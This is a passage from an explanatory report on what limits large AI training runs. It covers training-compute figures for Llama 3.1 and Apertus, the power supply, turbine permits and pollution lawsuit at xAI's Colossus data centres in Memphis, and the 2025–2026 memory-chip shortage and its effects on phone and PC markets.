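The Swiss universities EPFL and ETH Zurich released the model Apertus 70B in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It is better documented than Llama because its makers also published the training data and code. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gives most of the figures in the right-hand column below. The electricity figures cover the chips but not cooling or other overheads.

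| | Llama 3.1 405B | Apertus 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 405 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 39 | 214 |
| Compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 6.7 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chips | up to 16,384 H100s | up to 4,096 GH200s |
| Chip-hours | 30.8 million | about 6 million |
| Electricity for the chips | 22 GWh at rated power | about 5 GWh |

With 20 training tokens per parameter, the same compute would have produced a model of about 240 billion parameters. It might have had a lower loss, but generating each token would have taken more than three times as much compute.

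Chips can also be available and still underperform, as they did in the training of Apertus. At the speed the team measured on 4,096 chips, training on 15 trillion tokens should take 59 days, but the team considered 90 days realistic after allowing for overheads. The early runs were erratic, partly because of a bug in an Nvidia driver and partly because the storage system could not deliver the text steadily. To fix the storage problem, engineers moved the 63 terabytes of tokenised text from hard disks to flash storage (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026, *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps*).

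The final run is also only part of what a project consumes. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) records about 2 million chip-hours of further training for the follow-up model, while the project as a whole received 9 million.

Outsiders have to rely on estimates for the largest models. Epoch AI puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 13 times Llama 3.1 405B. It finds that compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that the largest runs now draw more than 100 MW. When developers disclose too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers compute from test scores, which is much weaker evidence than a published count of chips and hours. Grok 4 came out in July 2025 and was still the largest run on Epoch AI's list in September 2026. At fivefold annual growth, a run several times larger should have appeared by then. Either growth has slowed or developers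 have become more secretive, and it isn't possible to tell which from the public figures.

### What would have stopped a run ten times larger in 2024

A run of 3.8 × 10^26 FLOP with the same methods and duration would have needed 160,000 H100s and 270 MW of power. It would also have needed about 36 trillion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter, or about 56 trillion by Meta's scaling law.

There would probably have been enough text. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words. Much of it is poor quality, but a developer could have filtered out 90% of it and still had about 67 trillion tokens, enough for one run without repeating any text.

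Electricity would have been harder to obtain, because few sites had 270 MW to spare. But some large data centres already needed hundreds of megawatts, and Amazon had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, although two utilities were challenging anything above 300 MW. A developer could also have divided the run between sites.

Chips were the most likely obstacle. Meta's whole cluster had 24,000, and 160,000 would have cost over $5 billion. More money could not have increased the supply quickly. Epoch AI found at the time that production depended on high-bandwidth memory and on advanced packaging, which joins the memory and the processor on one base, and both were already short of capacity.

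A developer could have used fewer chips by calculating with 8-bit numbers and training for longer. NVIDIA rates the H100 as twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers Meta used, and a 144-day run needs half as many chips as a 72-day run. Together, these measures would have reduced the requirement to about 40,000 chips. Developers have often trained for longer, and Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. But 8-bit training was still unusual in 2024, and a longer run delays the finished model. Grok 4 passed ten times Llama's training compute within a year of Llama's release, so the chip shortage delayed a run of this size only briefly.

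## Colossus in Memphis: finding electricity for a gigawatt of chips

The largest known training run produced Grok 4, a model from xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023. xAI trained it at Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, where the chips arrived well before enough grid power did. The case is unusually well documented because Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, bought xAI in February 2026 and then sold shares to the public, which required it to publish details that most AI developers keep private.

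### Colossus 1: 100,000 chips and 8 MW

xAI began by converting an old Electrolux appliance factory. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026), a timeline based on satellite images, permits and company statements, dates the first construction work to 24 April 2024 and has 100,000 H100s running by 2 September. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, its filing for investors, gives 122 days for this first cluster and contrasts that with about two years for a typical 100 MW data centre. The comparison is generous to xAI, because the benchmark is for a new building on empty land.

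The existing building did not have enough electricity for Colossus. The site's initial grid supply was 8 MW, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's massive AI data center gets unlocked*. At 1,700 W per chip, including cooling, that would power 4,700 H100s, less than 5% of the cluster.

Utilities had told Musk's team that a full supply would take years, according to *Colossus 1 & 2*, a profile by the energy-data firm Cleanview. So xAI generated its own electricity. Gas generators on trailers began arriving in June 2024, and aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines on the site at the peak. Engineers call this behind-the-meter power because it reaches the customer without passing through the utility's meter.

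Grid power arrived slowly. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federally owned utility that supplies the region, approved 150 MW in early November 2024, but the site had no equipment to receive it. Fortune (2025) reported in January that the city's utility still had to build a substation, at xAI's expense, and was reviewing a request for another 150 MW. The first 150 MW was flowing by May 2025. By then xAI had doubled the cluster to 200,000 chips and had run it for about eight months almost entirely on its own generators.

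Cleanview believes from satellite images that the second 150 MW has since arrived. xAI removed most of the turbines and kept 12, with a combined capacity of about 198 MW. The building, which Anthropic has rented since mid-2026, now holds about 340 MW of computing equipment.

### Colossus 2: a private power station across the state line

xAI began work on a second, much larger data centre in Memphis in February 2025. This time it bought the site of a former Duke Energy power station in Southaven, Mississippi, just over the state line, filled it with turbines and ran cables to the data centre. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) suggests that xAI may have chosen Mississippi to get approval faster.

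SpaceX says the first cluster at Colossus 2, with 110,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips and 210 MW, took 91 days to build, and a second of the same size, with newer GB300s, took 64. Epoch AI dates these clusters to October 2025 and April 2026. The power station grew with them, from 18 turbines in summer 2025 to 27 at the end of that year and 59 by mid-May 2026. By July, state regulators counted 69 turbines with a total capacity of about 1,775 MW (Gaffney, 2026, *SpaceXAI's Colossus data center is fueling a massive backlash*), and Colossus 2 still had no grid power.

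Around 1 December 2026, TVA announced that it had connected Colossus 2, which had by then run on turbines alone for over a year. Musk put the new supply at almost a gigawatt. *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (Skidmore, 2026) reports that TVA did not confirm that figure or disclose how much power was available immediately.

### How much of the gigawatt was running

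Published figures for Colossus differ partly because they measure different things. One is the rated power of the installed chips and servers, often called IT power or nameplate compute. Another is the supply available from turbines and the grid, which also has to cover cooling. A third is the power the chips actually draw, which neither SpaceX nor TVA publishes.

In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 was the first training cluster to reach a gigawatt and would reach 1.5 GW by April (24.KG, *Компания Маска первая в мире преодолела порог в 1 гигаватт вычислений*). Epoch AI's estimates, which rely mainly on counting cooling equipment in satellite images, were far lower at first. The company-wide totals SpaceX (2026) gave on its August earnings call are much closer.

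| Date | Musk or SpaceX | Epoch AI's estimate of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | 1 GW at Colossus 2 | 239 MW at Colossus 2 |
| End of March 2026 | 1 GW, whole company | 830 MW at both sites (early April) |
| End of June 2026 | 1.4 GW, whole company | 1,286 MW at both sites (mid-June) |

SpaceX's own filing undermines the January claim. It lists two completed clusters at Colossus 2, totaling 430 MW, and another 400 MW still to come. Musk was probably counting equipment that xAI had ordered or was still installing. The 1.5 GW has also been delayed, and Epoch AI now expects it in early 2027.

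Even so, the IT power of xAI's largest site rose from 139 MW in September 2024 to 946 MW in June 2026, roughly tripling each year.

Cooling can limit the chips too. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1 fell from 340 MW to 268 MW in September 2025, while xAI was replacing its chillers with cooling towers, and recovered in November. Skidmore says it is unclear how much of the Memphis capacity is operational and how much is installed without power, so there is no public count of chips idle for lack of power.

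The turbines at Southaven could generate nearly twice the power needed by the chips they served. Some of the extra capacity went to cooling, and some was probably for the next expansion. A site without a grid connection also needs its own reserve, because turbines break down and need maintenance. On a grid, hundreds of power stations share that reserve.

### Why grid power is slow

A large new customer first needs an interconnection study. The utility's engineers simulate the network with the new load added, at the hour of highest demand and with an important line or power station out of service. If a line would overload, someone has to reinforce it before the customer can connect. When many customers apply at once, the result for each depends on which others go ahead, so a single withdrawal can force the engineers to redo the studies.

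Utilities size their systems for the hour of highest demand. On a mild night much of that capacity is idle, and a new data centre could easily use it. But a data centre that runs at full power all year is also running at full power on the hottest afternoon, so a 1 GW site adds a gigawatt to the peak, and the utility needs generation and lines to cover it.

The next stage is construction, which includes a substation with large transformers that manufacturers build to order. The IEA found in 2025 that waits for transformers and cables had doubled in three years, and that a new transmission line takes four to eight years in advanced economies.

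If the region is also short of generation, the utility needs new power stations. Waits for some large gas turbines now exceed five years, according to an Oak Ridge report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* (2026). TVA's long-term plan calls for 11 to 32 GW of additional generation by 2040.

Cleanview puts the wait for the whole process at more than five years in Virginia and in the area of PJM, the largest US grid operator. Freedom Bunker's *Useless Without Transmission* (2026) repeats a US figure of 3.7 years just for permission to connect, which a social media post attributed to Goldman Sachs. The post is weak evidence for the exact number, though the figure fits the others. Memphis was quicker than any of these. TVA supplied the first 150 MW about a year after xAI arrived, and connected Colossus 2 about 21 months after work there began.

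In October 2026 the Department of Energy announced a $581 million programme of 84 projects to add about 2.5 GW of grid capacity in TVA's region, enough for only two or three sites the size of Colossus 2. The federal government is paying $250 million of the cost.

### The ways round the queue

Mobile gas turbines were the fastest option for xAI. Many are aeroderivative, or based on aircraft engines, so they can be moved by trailer and started within minutes. They are also relatively inefficient. With gas at $4 per million British thermal units, a turbine that converts 35% of the gas's energy into electricity uses about 4 cents of fuel per kilowatt-hour. A modern combined-cycle plant needs about 40% less gas because it uses the exhaust heat to drive a second turbine, but it takes years to build.

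Mississippi has permitted 41 permanent turbines at Southaven, with a total capacity of about 1.2 GW, which are supposed to replace the mobile ones. xAI estimated in its application that they could emit more than 6 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, according to Floodlight's *Mississippi regulators greenlight xAI's Southaven power plant despite strong public opposition*. If the plant ran at full power all year, that would be about 0.57 tons per megawatt-hour, compared with around 0.4 for a typical combined-cycle plant.

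The application also lists potential emissions of over 1,300 tons of harmful air pollutants a year, or 1.1 tons per megawatt of capacity. The plaintiffs in a lawsuit against xAI estimated that the first 27 mobile turbines could emit 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides alone, or 3.4 tons per megawatt. These estimates come from opposing parties, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the mobile turbines, which were the quick option, were considerably dirtier for the people nearby.

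Batteries are quick to install, but they only store electricity. Colossus 1 has about 150 MW of them as backup for outages and times of high demand, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus is fully operational with 200,000 GPUs backed by Tesla batteries*. At Colossus 2, batteries smooth out peaks in demand. This matters more there than on a large grid, because a few dozen turbines would otherwise have to absorb the sudden swings in a training run's power use.

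A data centre could also agree to use less power when the grid is under strain. If a site ran at half power for the 100 most difficult hours of the year, it would lose the equivalent of 50 full hours out of 8,760, or 0.6% of its annual computation, and halve its contribution to the peak. A developer with expensive chips should accept that if it gets the site connected even a few weeks sooner. But the utility must be able to rely on the reduction, and a data centre answering live requests has less freedom to cut power than one running a training job.

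Finally, a developer can divide a training run among several sites, each with a smaller connection. The copies of the model must then exchange their parameter changes over long distances. For a run like that of Llama 3.1 405B, that means sending 810 gigabytes every six seconds, or about 1.1 trillion bits per second. One pair of modern optical fibres can carry many times that, and a signal takes only about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometres. Google trained the largest version of its first Gemini model across several data centres in 2023. The method requires more networking and is more complicated to operate, and a fault at one site can delay all the others.

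| Option | Time to first power | Main cost | Emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile gas turbines | months | rent or purchase, inefficient fuel use | highest locally |
| Permanent gas plant | years | construction, long wait for turbines | lower per unit of power |
| Batteries | months | purchase; something must charge them | none on site |
| Flexible demand | shortens the wait for the grid | a little lost computation | those of existing plants |
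| Several smaller sites | depends on each local grid | networking, more complicated operation | those of each local grid |

In July 2026 the investment firm Brookfield and the utility NextEra announced a more conventional project, a campus in Paducah, Kentucky, with 1.2 GW of computing load, 2 GW of its own gas generation and 2.6 GW of batteries. It will be complete in 2032, according to POWER's *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site*. xAI installed a comparable amount of gas generation at Southaven in about a year, largely because it did not wait for air permits.

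### The turbine permits and the lawsuit

At Colossus 1, xAI relied on an exemption for turbines that stay in one place for no more than 364 days. The county granted a permit for 15 permanent turbines in July 2025. A local group and the NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, appealed, but the county's air pollution board upheld the permit by six votes to one that December, Tri-State Defender reported.

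Mississippi's environmental regulator likewise decided in July 2025 that the Southaven turbines needed no permit, because it counted them as mobile when they stood on flatbed trailers. The federal Environmental Protection Agency took the opposite view of such turbines in January 2026, according to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*. The NAACP sued in April 2026 and asked in May for an emergency order to shut the turbines down. xAI replied that its data centres "cannot currently function" without them.

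The neighbours object to the noise and the exhaust. A resident told Gaffney that the constant drone keeps her children awake, and a $7 million sound wall has done little to help. The NAACP later estimated that the enlarged plant could emit more than 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides, 400 tons of fine particles and 47 tons of formaldehyde a year, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. The organisation links these pollutants to asthma, heart disease and cancer. Those links are well established in general, but the figures are calculated potential emissions. They don't measure how much pollution people nearby have breathed or establish whether it has made anyone ill. About 94% of the Tennessee residents within five miles of the plant are Black, which is one reason the NAACP took up the case.

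xAI did not help itself by being vague about the scale. It had acknowledged 27 turbines when correspondence with regulators showed 59, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. The company has maintained throughout that no permits are required.

The US Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in June, arguing that the data centre was important to national security and that the government could end the case. Judge Debra Brown rejected that on 19 October 2026. On 30 October she refused xAI's request to dismiss the suit and found that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's rules. The ruling is a serious setback for xAI's main defence, but not a final judgment. By early November the court had not ruled on the request to stop the turbines. According to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction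 without water permits, Mississippi alleges*, the state regulator responded that it is not a party to the case and that the order does not bind it.

Mississippi's permit board upheld the permit for the 41 permanent turbines after a hearing on 9 and 10 November, according to *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* (Ireland, 2026). The company reportedly agreed in July to remove the 69 temporary turbines within a year. But Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026) reports that the permanent ones are late, so the regulator has let some of the temporary ones run for five more months.

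xAI faces smaller penalties for starting construction in Southaven without water permits. It told investors that the fines could reach $6.1 million, and that it was cooperating with the regulator.

### Opposition as a limit on power

A fine of that size has no practical effect on a project like this. Epoch AI puts the capital cost of Colossus 2 at $35.8 billion. If the equipment lasts four years, it loses about $25 million of value a day, so the fine equals about six hours of depreciation. But paying more does not lift a court order or a refused permit. According to The Decoder, SpaceX warned investors in its filing that injunctions or revoked permits could harm its AI business.

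Local opposition has not stopped Colossus so far. Hundreds of people attended a hearing in Southaven in February 2026 to denounce the plant, and no resident spoke for it at the board's March meeting, but the board approved it unanimously. Opponents had more success in St. Charles, Missouri, which adopted a one-year ban on new data centres in August 2025. That December more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a national moratorium, and Senator Bernie Sanders called for one too.

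A local ban mostly moves a project somewhere else, as xAI's use of a site across the state line suggests. A national moratorium would be much harder to avoid. Whether one passes probably depends more on electricity bills than on air pollution near individual sites, because bills affect many more voters. SpaceX has pledged to pay for all the new power infrastructure its data centres need. The pledge covers the substation and the lines, but not the effect of higher demand on the price of generation.

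Data centres use enough electricity that supplying them could become a national issue. ThinkTennessee's *Powering the Boom* (2026) finds that data centres in TVA's region use 7.2 times as much electricity as they did five years ago, and that households have had the largest increases in electricity costs. Data centres use 4 to 5% of electricity across the United States, and Gaffney cites a projection by the Electric Power Research Institute that their share will reach 9 to 17% by 2030. The wide range reflects how uncertain future demand is.

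Data centres worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, and the IEA projected in 2025 that they would use about 945 TWh in 2030, a little under 3% of the world's electricity. Running continuously for a year at its June 2026 IT power, Colossus 2 would use 8.3 TWh, equal to 2% of what all data centres used in 2024. So the world has enough electricity for AI, but it is difficult to get a gigawatt to one place within a year or two.

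### What the shortage cost xAI

Electricity did not stop Colossus or delay it for long, at least compared with other developers' projects, since both sites were running within months. Colossus 2 missed Musk's target for April 2026, but the public record doesn't show whether power, chips, cooling or over-optimism was responsible.

The shortage raised the cost. In 2026 SpaceX agreed to buy mobile turbines and related equipment for about $2 billion and further turbines for $925 million, according to Cleanview. These purchases equal about 8% of the capital cost of Colossus 2, though some of the turbines may serve other sites, and the sum excludes rent and fuel. At 4 cents a kilowatt-hour, fuel for a constant 1.2 GW would cost roughly $420 million a year, compared with almost $9 billion a year in depreciation on the data centre itself.

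These proportions explain why xAI didn't wait. If an idle data centre loses $25 million a day, turbines worth $2.9 billion pay for themselves by getting it running about four months sooner. By the same reasoning, almost any AI developer with chips in hand should pay for expensive power instead of waiting for cheap power. But the neighbours had to live with some of the pollution. Judge Brown's reading of the rules also implies that xAI needed permits and pollution controls from the start, and getting them first would have delayed the turbines.

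The project also carried more legal risk than its speed suggests, because until December 2026 a single court order could have shut down Colossus 2 completely. The TVA connection should now keep much of it running even if the NAACP wins, provided the supply is close to Musk's figure.

SpaceX now builds power capacity ahead of its chips. On the August call, Musk said the company wants "far more power, cooling and electrical equipment" than GPUs, because the GPUs cost so much more. The tentative target is 20 GW of power and cooling by the end of 2027. Musk expects about 15 GW of that to be ready, supporting closer to 10 GW of computing than 5. These numbers deserve caution, given the record on earlier targets. Musk named memory chips, rather than electricity, as the factor that currently limits AI.

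## The memory-chip shortage that began in 2025

The shortage that Musk described on SpaceX's August call began in 2025, when AI companies wanted more memory than the world's three main manufacturers could make. AI chips and ordinary devices use memory from the same factories, so the shortage soon spread to phones, laptops and cars.

### The three parts of an AI chip

Chip factories print circuits on wafers, discs of silicon 30 centimetres across, then cut the wafers into rectangles called dies. The logic die does the arithmetic. Companies such as Nvidia design it, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which has about 90% of the world's most advanced chipmaking capacity, makes it. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, 15–50% of these dies typically fail testing. Large ones fail more often because they are more likely to contain a flaw.

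The second part is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). SK Hynix and Samsung make it in South Korea, and Micron, an American company, makes it mainly in Asia. Each HBM stack contains 8 or 12 dies of DRAM, the working memory of computers and phones, on top of a base die that controls them.

The third part is the packaging. In TSMC's CoWoS process, the logic and the memory sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with wiring dense enough to carry data between them quickly. A packaging failure also ruins the logic dies and memory, so if 5% of packages fail, the designer needs about 5% more of both.

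A gigabyte of HBM takes much more wafer area than a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM. The vertical wires that run through every die to connect the layers, and the circuits for over a thousand parallel data lines, take up space that could have held memory cells. Stacking also adds losses, because one bad layer in a 12-layer stack can spoil the other eleven. If each layer has a 98% chance of working and bonding properly, the whole stack works only 78% of the time (0.98^12).

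Micron's *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) state that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) takes three times as much wafer capacity per gigabyte as DDR5, the current standard memory for computers, and that this ratio rises with each generation of HBM. Nvidia's B300 chip carries 288 gigabytes of HBM. The wafer capacity used to make it could instead produce about 864 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for 72 phones with 12 gigabytes each.

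### From packaging to memory

Four American companies, Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, design most of the leading AI chips. Epoch AI estimated how much of the world's supply of each part they used:

| Share used by the four designers | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q4 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 98% | 99% | 84% |
| HBM, by value | 64% | 85% | 97% |

Packaging was the first limit, but it eased as TSMC raised its packaging capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a month at the end of 2025. Meanwhile, newer chips needed more memory than the H100's 80 gigabytes, and HBM became scarcer than packaging. Logic was easier to get. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) puts the four designers' share of leading-edge logic wafers at only about 11%. The rest went into phones, PCs and other products, so an AI company that needed more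 wafers could outbid another customer instead of waiting for a new factory.

Memory makers had sold everything they could produce, which is stronger evidence that memory was the limit than the four designers' high share of HBM and CoWoS packaging. Hardly anyone except AI companies buys either, so the designers would take most of both even without a shortage. Chinese companies also stockpiled HBM in late 2024 and then largely dropped out of the market because of US export controls, which explains part of the rise in the designers' share from 64% to 97%.

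The four designers' spending on components more than doubled in a year, and memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase:

| Component spending | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion |
| CoWoS packaging | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion |
| Logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion |

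By the last quarter of 2025, memory made up 63% of component costs. Epoch AI gives a range of 54–73%, which allows for all its cost estimates being wrong in the direction that shifts memory's share the most.

The companies don't publish these figures, so Epoch AI estimates them. It uses each designer's revenue to infer how many chips it sold, adds unsold stock, and works out what parts the chips needed, allowing for failures. It dates the demand for parts 8 to 10 weeks before the sales, because factories use the parts before the finished chips are sold.

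Epoch AI then divides this demand by an estimate of world supply. For logic, the estimate starts from TSMC's accounts. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned about $8 billion from its 3-nanometre process, its most advanced in wide use. At $20,000 a wafer, that is about 400,000 wafers. For packaging, Epoch AI assumes steady growth between analysts' year-end capacity figures. For HBM, it relies on Micron's statement that the market was worth $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

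Epoch AI's annual results are more reliable than its quarterly ones. For early 2025, many of its simulations put demand for packaging above the total supply, which is impossible. It also gives two figures for the share of logic wafers in 2024, 7% in one publication and 11% in another. Most outside estimates are close to Epoch AI's. For example, the research firm TrendForce puts Nvidia's share of HBM in 2025 at 68%, compared with Epoch AI's 69%. The agreement on packaging is weaker evidence, because some of the same analysts supplied the capacity figures. But errors of this size could not close the gap between about 10% for logic and about 90% for packaging and HBM.

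### Why supply responded slowly

The memory business has long alternated between shortage and glut. High prices lead manufacturers to build too much, prices collapse and they cut back (Fortune, 2026). The last glut was severe, with 31 weeks' worth of unsold memory in early 2023, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*. Manufacturers cut production and investment. A new factory takes at least two years to build and equip, according to CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, so the projects manufacturers put off in 2023 could have been producing by 2025.

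Supply is slow to catch up because new factories take years to build. In December 2025 Micron expected the first wafers from a new factory in Idaho in mid-2027. A second was to open there by the end of 2028, and one in New York would supply chips from 2030. Equipping a finished building is much faster. *With this year's memory sold out, SK hynix moves ahead* (Park, 2026) reported that SK Hynix began installing machines at its M15X factory in October 2025 and planned to start mass production by February 2026. The main shortage is therefore of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where the machines stand.

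The supply of chipmaking machines also limits production. Only the Dutch company ASML makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. In March 2026 SK Hynix ordered about 30 of them for $8 billion, for delivery over roughly two years, according to DonanımHaber's *SK Hynix'ten ASML'e rekor sipariş*. ASML already had €38.8 billion of unfilled orders at the end of 2025.

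Manufacturers also chose to be cautious. PC Gamer's *'We have to support memory consumption for AI infrastructure'* reports that Samsung told investors in 2025 it would limit the risk of oversupply rather than expand rapidly. SK Hynix has since become bolder. *SK Hynix accelerates Yongin fab timeline by 12 years* (Wang, 2026) reports that the company brought forward the schedule for its huge Yongin site by 12 years and warned that even this would not meet demand. But it still hedges by putting up the buildings early and opening the clean rooms in stages as demand requires (권 and 박 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"[컨콜종합]*).

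Customers have tried to take on some of the risk. Epoch AI cites reports that major customers offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and even for the EUV machines. By September 2026, Micron had signed 26 long-term agreements that require customers to pay whether or not they take the chips. These customers have committed $32 billion in advance, mostly as cash deposits, according to 鲍 in *美光电话会：2027年产能已售75%，看不到供需平衡拐点，物理AI将成下一个爆发点*.

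This money makes it less risky to build, but it can't increase supply much in 2027. Micron is spending most of its latest budget increase on construction, largely for clean rooms that will be ready in late 2028 or later (Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours*). SK Hynix, which has an operating margin of 80%, plans to return about 100 trillion won (roughly $65 billion) to shareholders for 2026. It would be unlikely to do that if more cash could quickly produce more memory.

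### Prices and order books up to December 2026

Spending on HBM is a poor guide to scarcity, because newer chips carry more and better memory. The clearer evidence comes from ordinary DRAM.

DRAM contract prices, which large buyers agree with manufacturers, rose 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025, according to TrendForce data in Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026). TrendForce expected them to rise another 90–95% in the first quarter of 2026. They then rose about 80% in the second quarter and about 40% in the third (ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%*).

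Multiplying these figures gives a sevenfold price rise in a year. That is probably too high for the average buyer, because one figure was a forecast and much memory is sold under contracts with other terms. Revenue gives a safer estimate. The industry's DRAM revenue was $41.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and $192.6 billion a year later, according to UDN's *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*. Micron expected the industry to ship about 20% more memory in 2026. With that growth in shipments and a 4.7-fold rise in revenue, the average price per gigabyte must have risen almost fourfold.

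The price of ordinary memory also affects the price of HBM, because the two compete for the same wafers. In mid-2025 HBM3E, then the newest generation, cost over four times as much as the same amount of DDR5, according to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). It uses three times the wafer capacity, so a wafer of HBM3E earned at least a third more than a wafer of DDR5. A 50% rise in the price of DDR5 is enough to make DDR5 the higher earner. Buyers of HBM then have to pay more to keep manufacturers from switching back to DDR5, and Micron sold most of its HBM for 2027 at sharply higher prices.

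Buyers have as much trouble getting memory as paying for it. SK Hynix's HBM has been sold out since 2023. In October 2026 the company said all its DRAM and HBM was effectively sold out through 2029, and that customers had requested more than twice what it could supply. This slightly overstates the position, because signed long-term contracts cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, and the rest depends on talks with customers. Some of the requests may also be duplicates or hoarding. The contracts are better evidence of demand, because deposits make such orders expensive.

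There is less direct evidence of other parts standing idle for lack of memory. In late 2025, about 16% of CoWoS capacity was either unused or went to customers other than the four designers, but Epoch AI cannot tell how much was unused. Stronger evidence is that Nvidia is reportedly considering 8 layers of HBM instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra chip, and SK Hynix confirms that some customers are moving to lower stacks. Each chip would have a third less memory, but the same number of DRAM dies would supply 50% more chips. The memory would also cost 10–20% more per gigabit, because fewer layers share each base die. A designer would accept these drawbacks only if it could get the extra logic dies and packaging more easily than the memory.

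Even so, the shortage has not stopped AI computing from growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

### Phones, computers and other products

AI companies got their memory largely because they could afford it. Epoch AI estimates that the parts of an H200, the H100's successor, cost $3,480. If 60% of that is memory, doubling the price of memory adds about $2,100, or 6% of the $34,000 an H100 cost at release. Memory can be up to 30% of the component costs of phones and laptops, according to CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, and most of these products have much thinner margins.

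Mediasat's *IDC* (2026) summarises a forecast that the market research firm IDC published on 2 December 2026. Some of the 2025 figures below are calculated from the forecast's percentage changes.

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.27 billion | 1.09 billion | 953 million |
| Average phone price | about $455 | $586 | $682 |
| PCs shipped | about 296 million | 255 million | 227 million |

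Shipments of cheap phones are falling most. IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. Selling fewer cheap phones raises the average price even if no other phone becomes more expensive, so the table overstates the increase for a given model. The decline also affects poorer countries more. IDC expects phone shipments in 2027 to fall by 20.1% in the Middle East and Africa but by only 3% in the United States, according to Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026).

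These forecasts are uncertain. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects phone shipments to fall by 6% in 2027, half the drop IDC expects. But IDC has so far been too optimistic. In November 2025, its pessimistic scenario for 2026 was a fall of 5.2% (Kundu, 2026, *Smartphone sales are expected to drop 13% worldwide amid memory crunch*). It now expects a fall of 14%.

The shortage also affects products other than phones and PCs. Ericsson reports higher costs for mobile base stations. Carmakers are hit especially hard because they need a long time to test and approve a new supplier's parts. Nine American industry associations have asked the government for help, and Apple wants permission to use Chinese memory in some products. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, which stand to lose sales, oppose government intervention and opening the market to Chinese manufacturers.

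AI companies cannot take memory from other buyers indefinitely. CSIS cites estimates that data centres will use 50–70% of all memory chips made in 2026. If they took the rest, their memory supply would rise by 43–100%, which is less than one year's growth in AI computing at the recent rate. Further growth would have to come from new factories or from chips that need less memory for the same amount of calculation.

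### When the shortage might end

Most forecasts put the first relief in 2028, when several new factories open. IDC expects no relief before the second half of that year and thinks AI and servers will get the new capacity first. *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27* (Hwang, 2026) also gives 2028 as the likely turning point. *AI Has Rewritten the Semiconductor Memory Cycle* (Masters, 2026) predicts that new capacity won't make much difference before 2028 and that DRAM will stay tight through 2030.

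The manufacturers are more pessimistic. In October 2025 SK Hynix expected the shortage of HBM to last through 2027, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix* (2025). A year later it expected memory to be short until 2030 (UDN's *SK海力士：記憶體缺到2030年 已與14家主要客戶簽長約*). Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reports that Micron expects supply to be tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 and cannot see when it will match demand. Both companies benefit if customers believe these forecasts, because worried customers sign long contracts. But customers have also put down billions in deposits, so they presumably find the forecasts credible.

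Price increases are slowing, and TrendForce expects DRAM and HBM prices together to rise 15–20% in the last quarter of 2026. The slowdown is weak evidence that supply is catching up, because nearly half of purchases now fall under contracts with a price ceiling, and phone and PC makers are close to the most they can pay. The industry's history of gluts is a better reason to expect the shortage to end earlier. All three manufacturers are expanding at once, and if AI spending fell in 2028, the new factories could produce another glut.

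### Why logic wafers may be next

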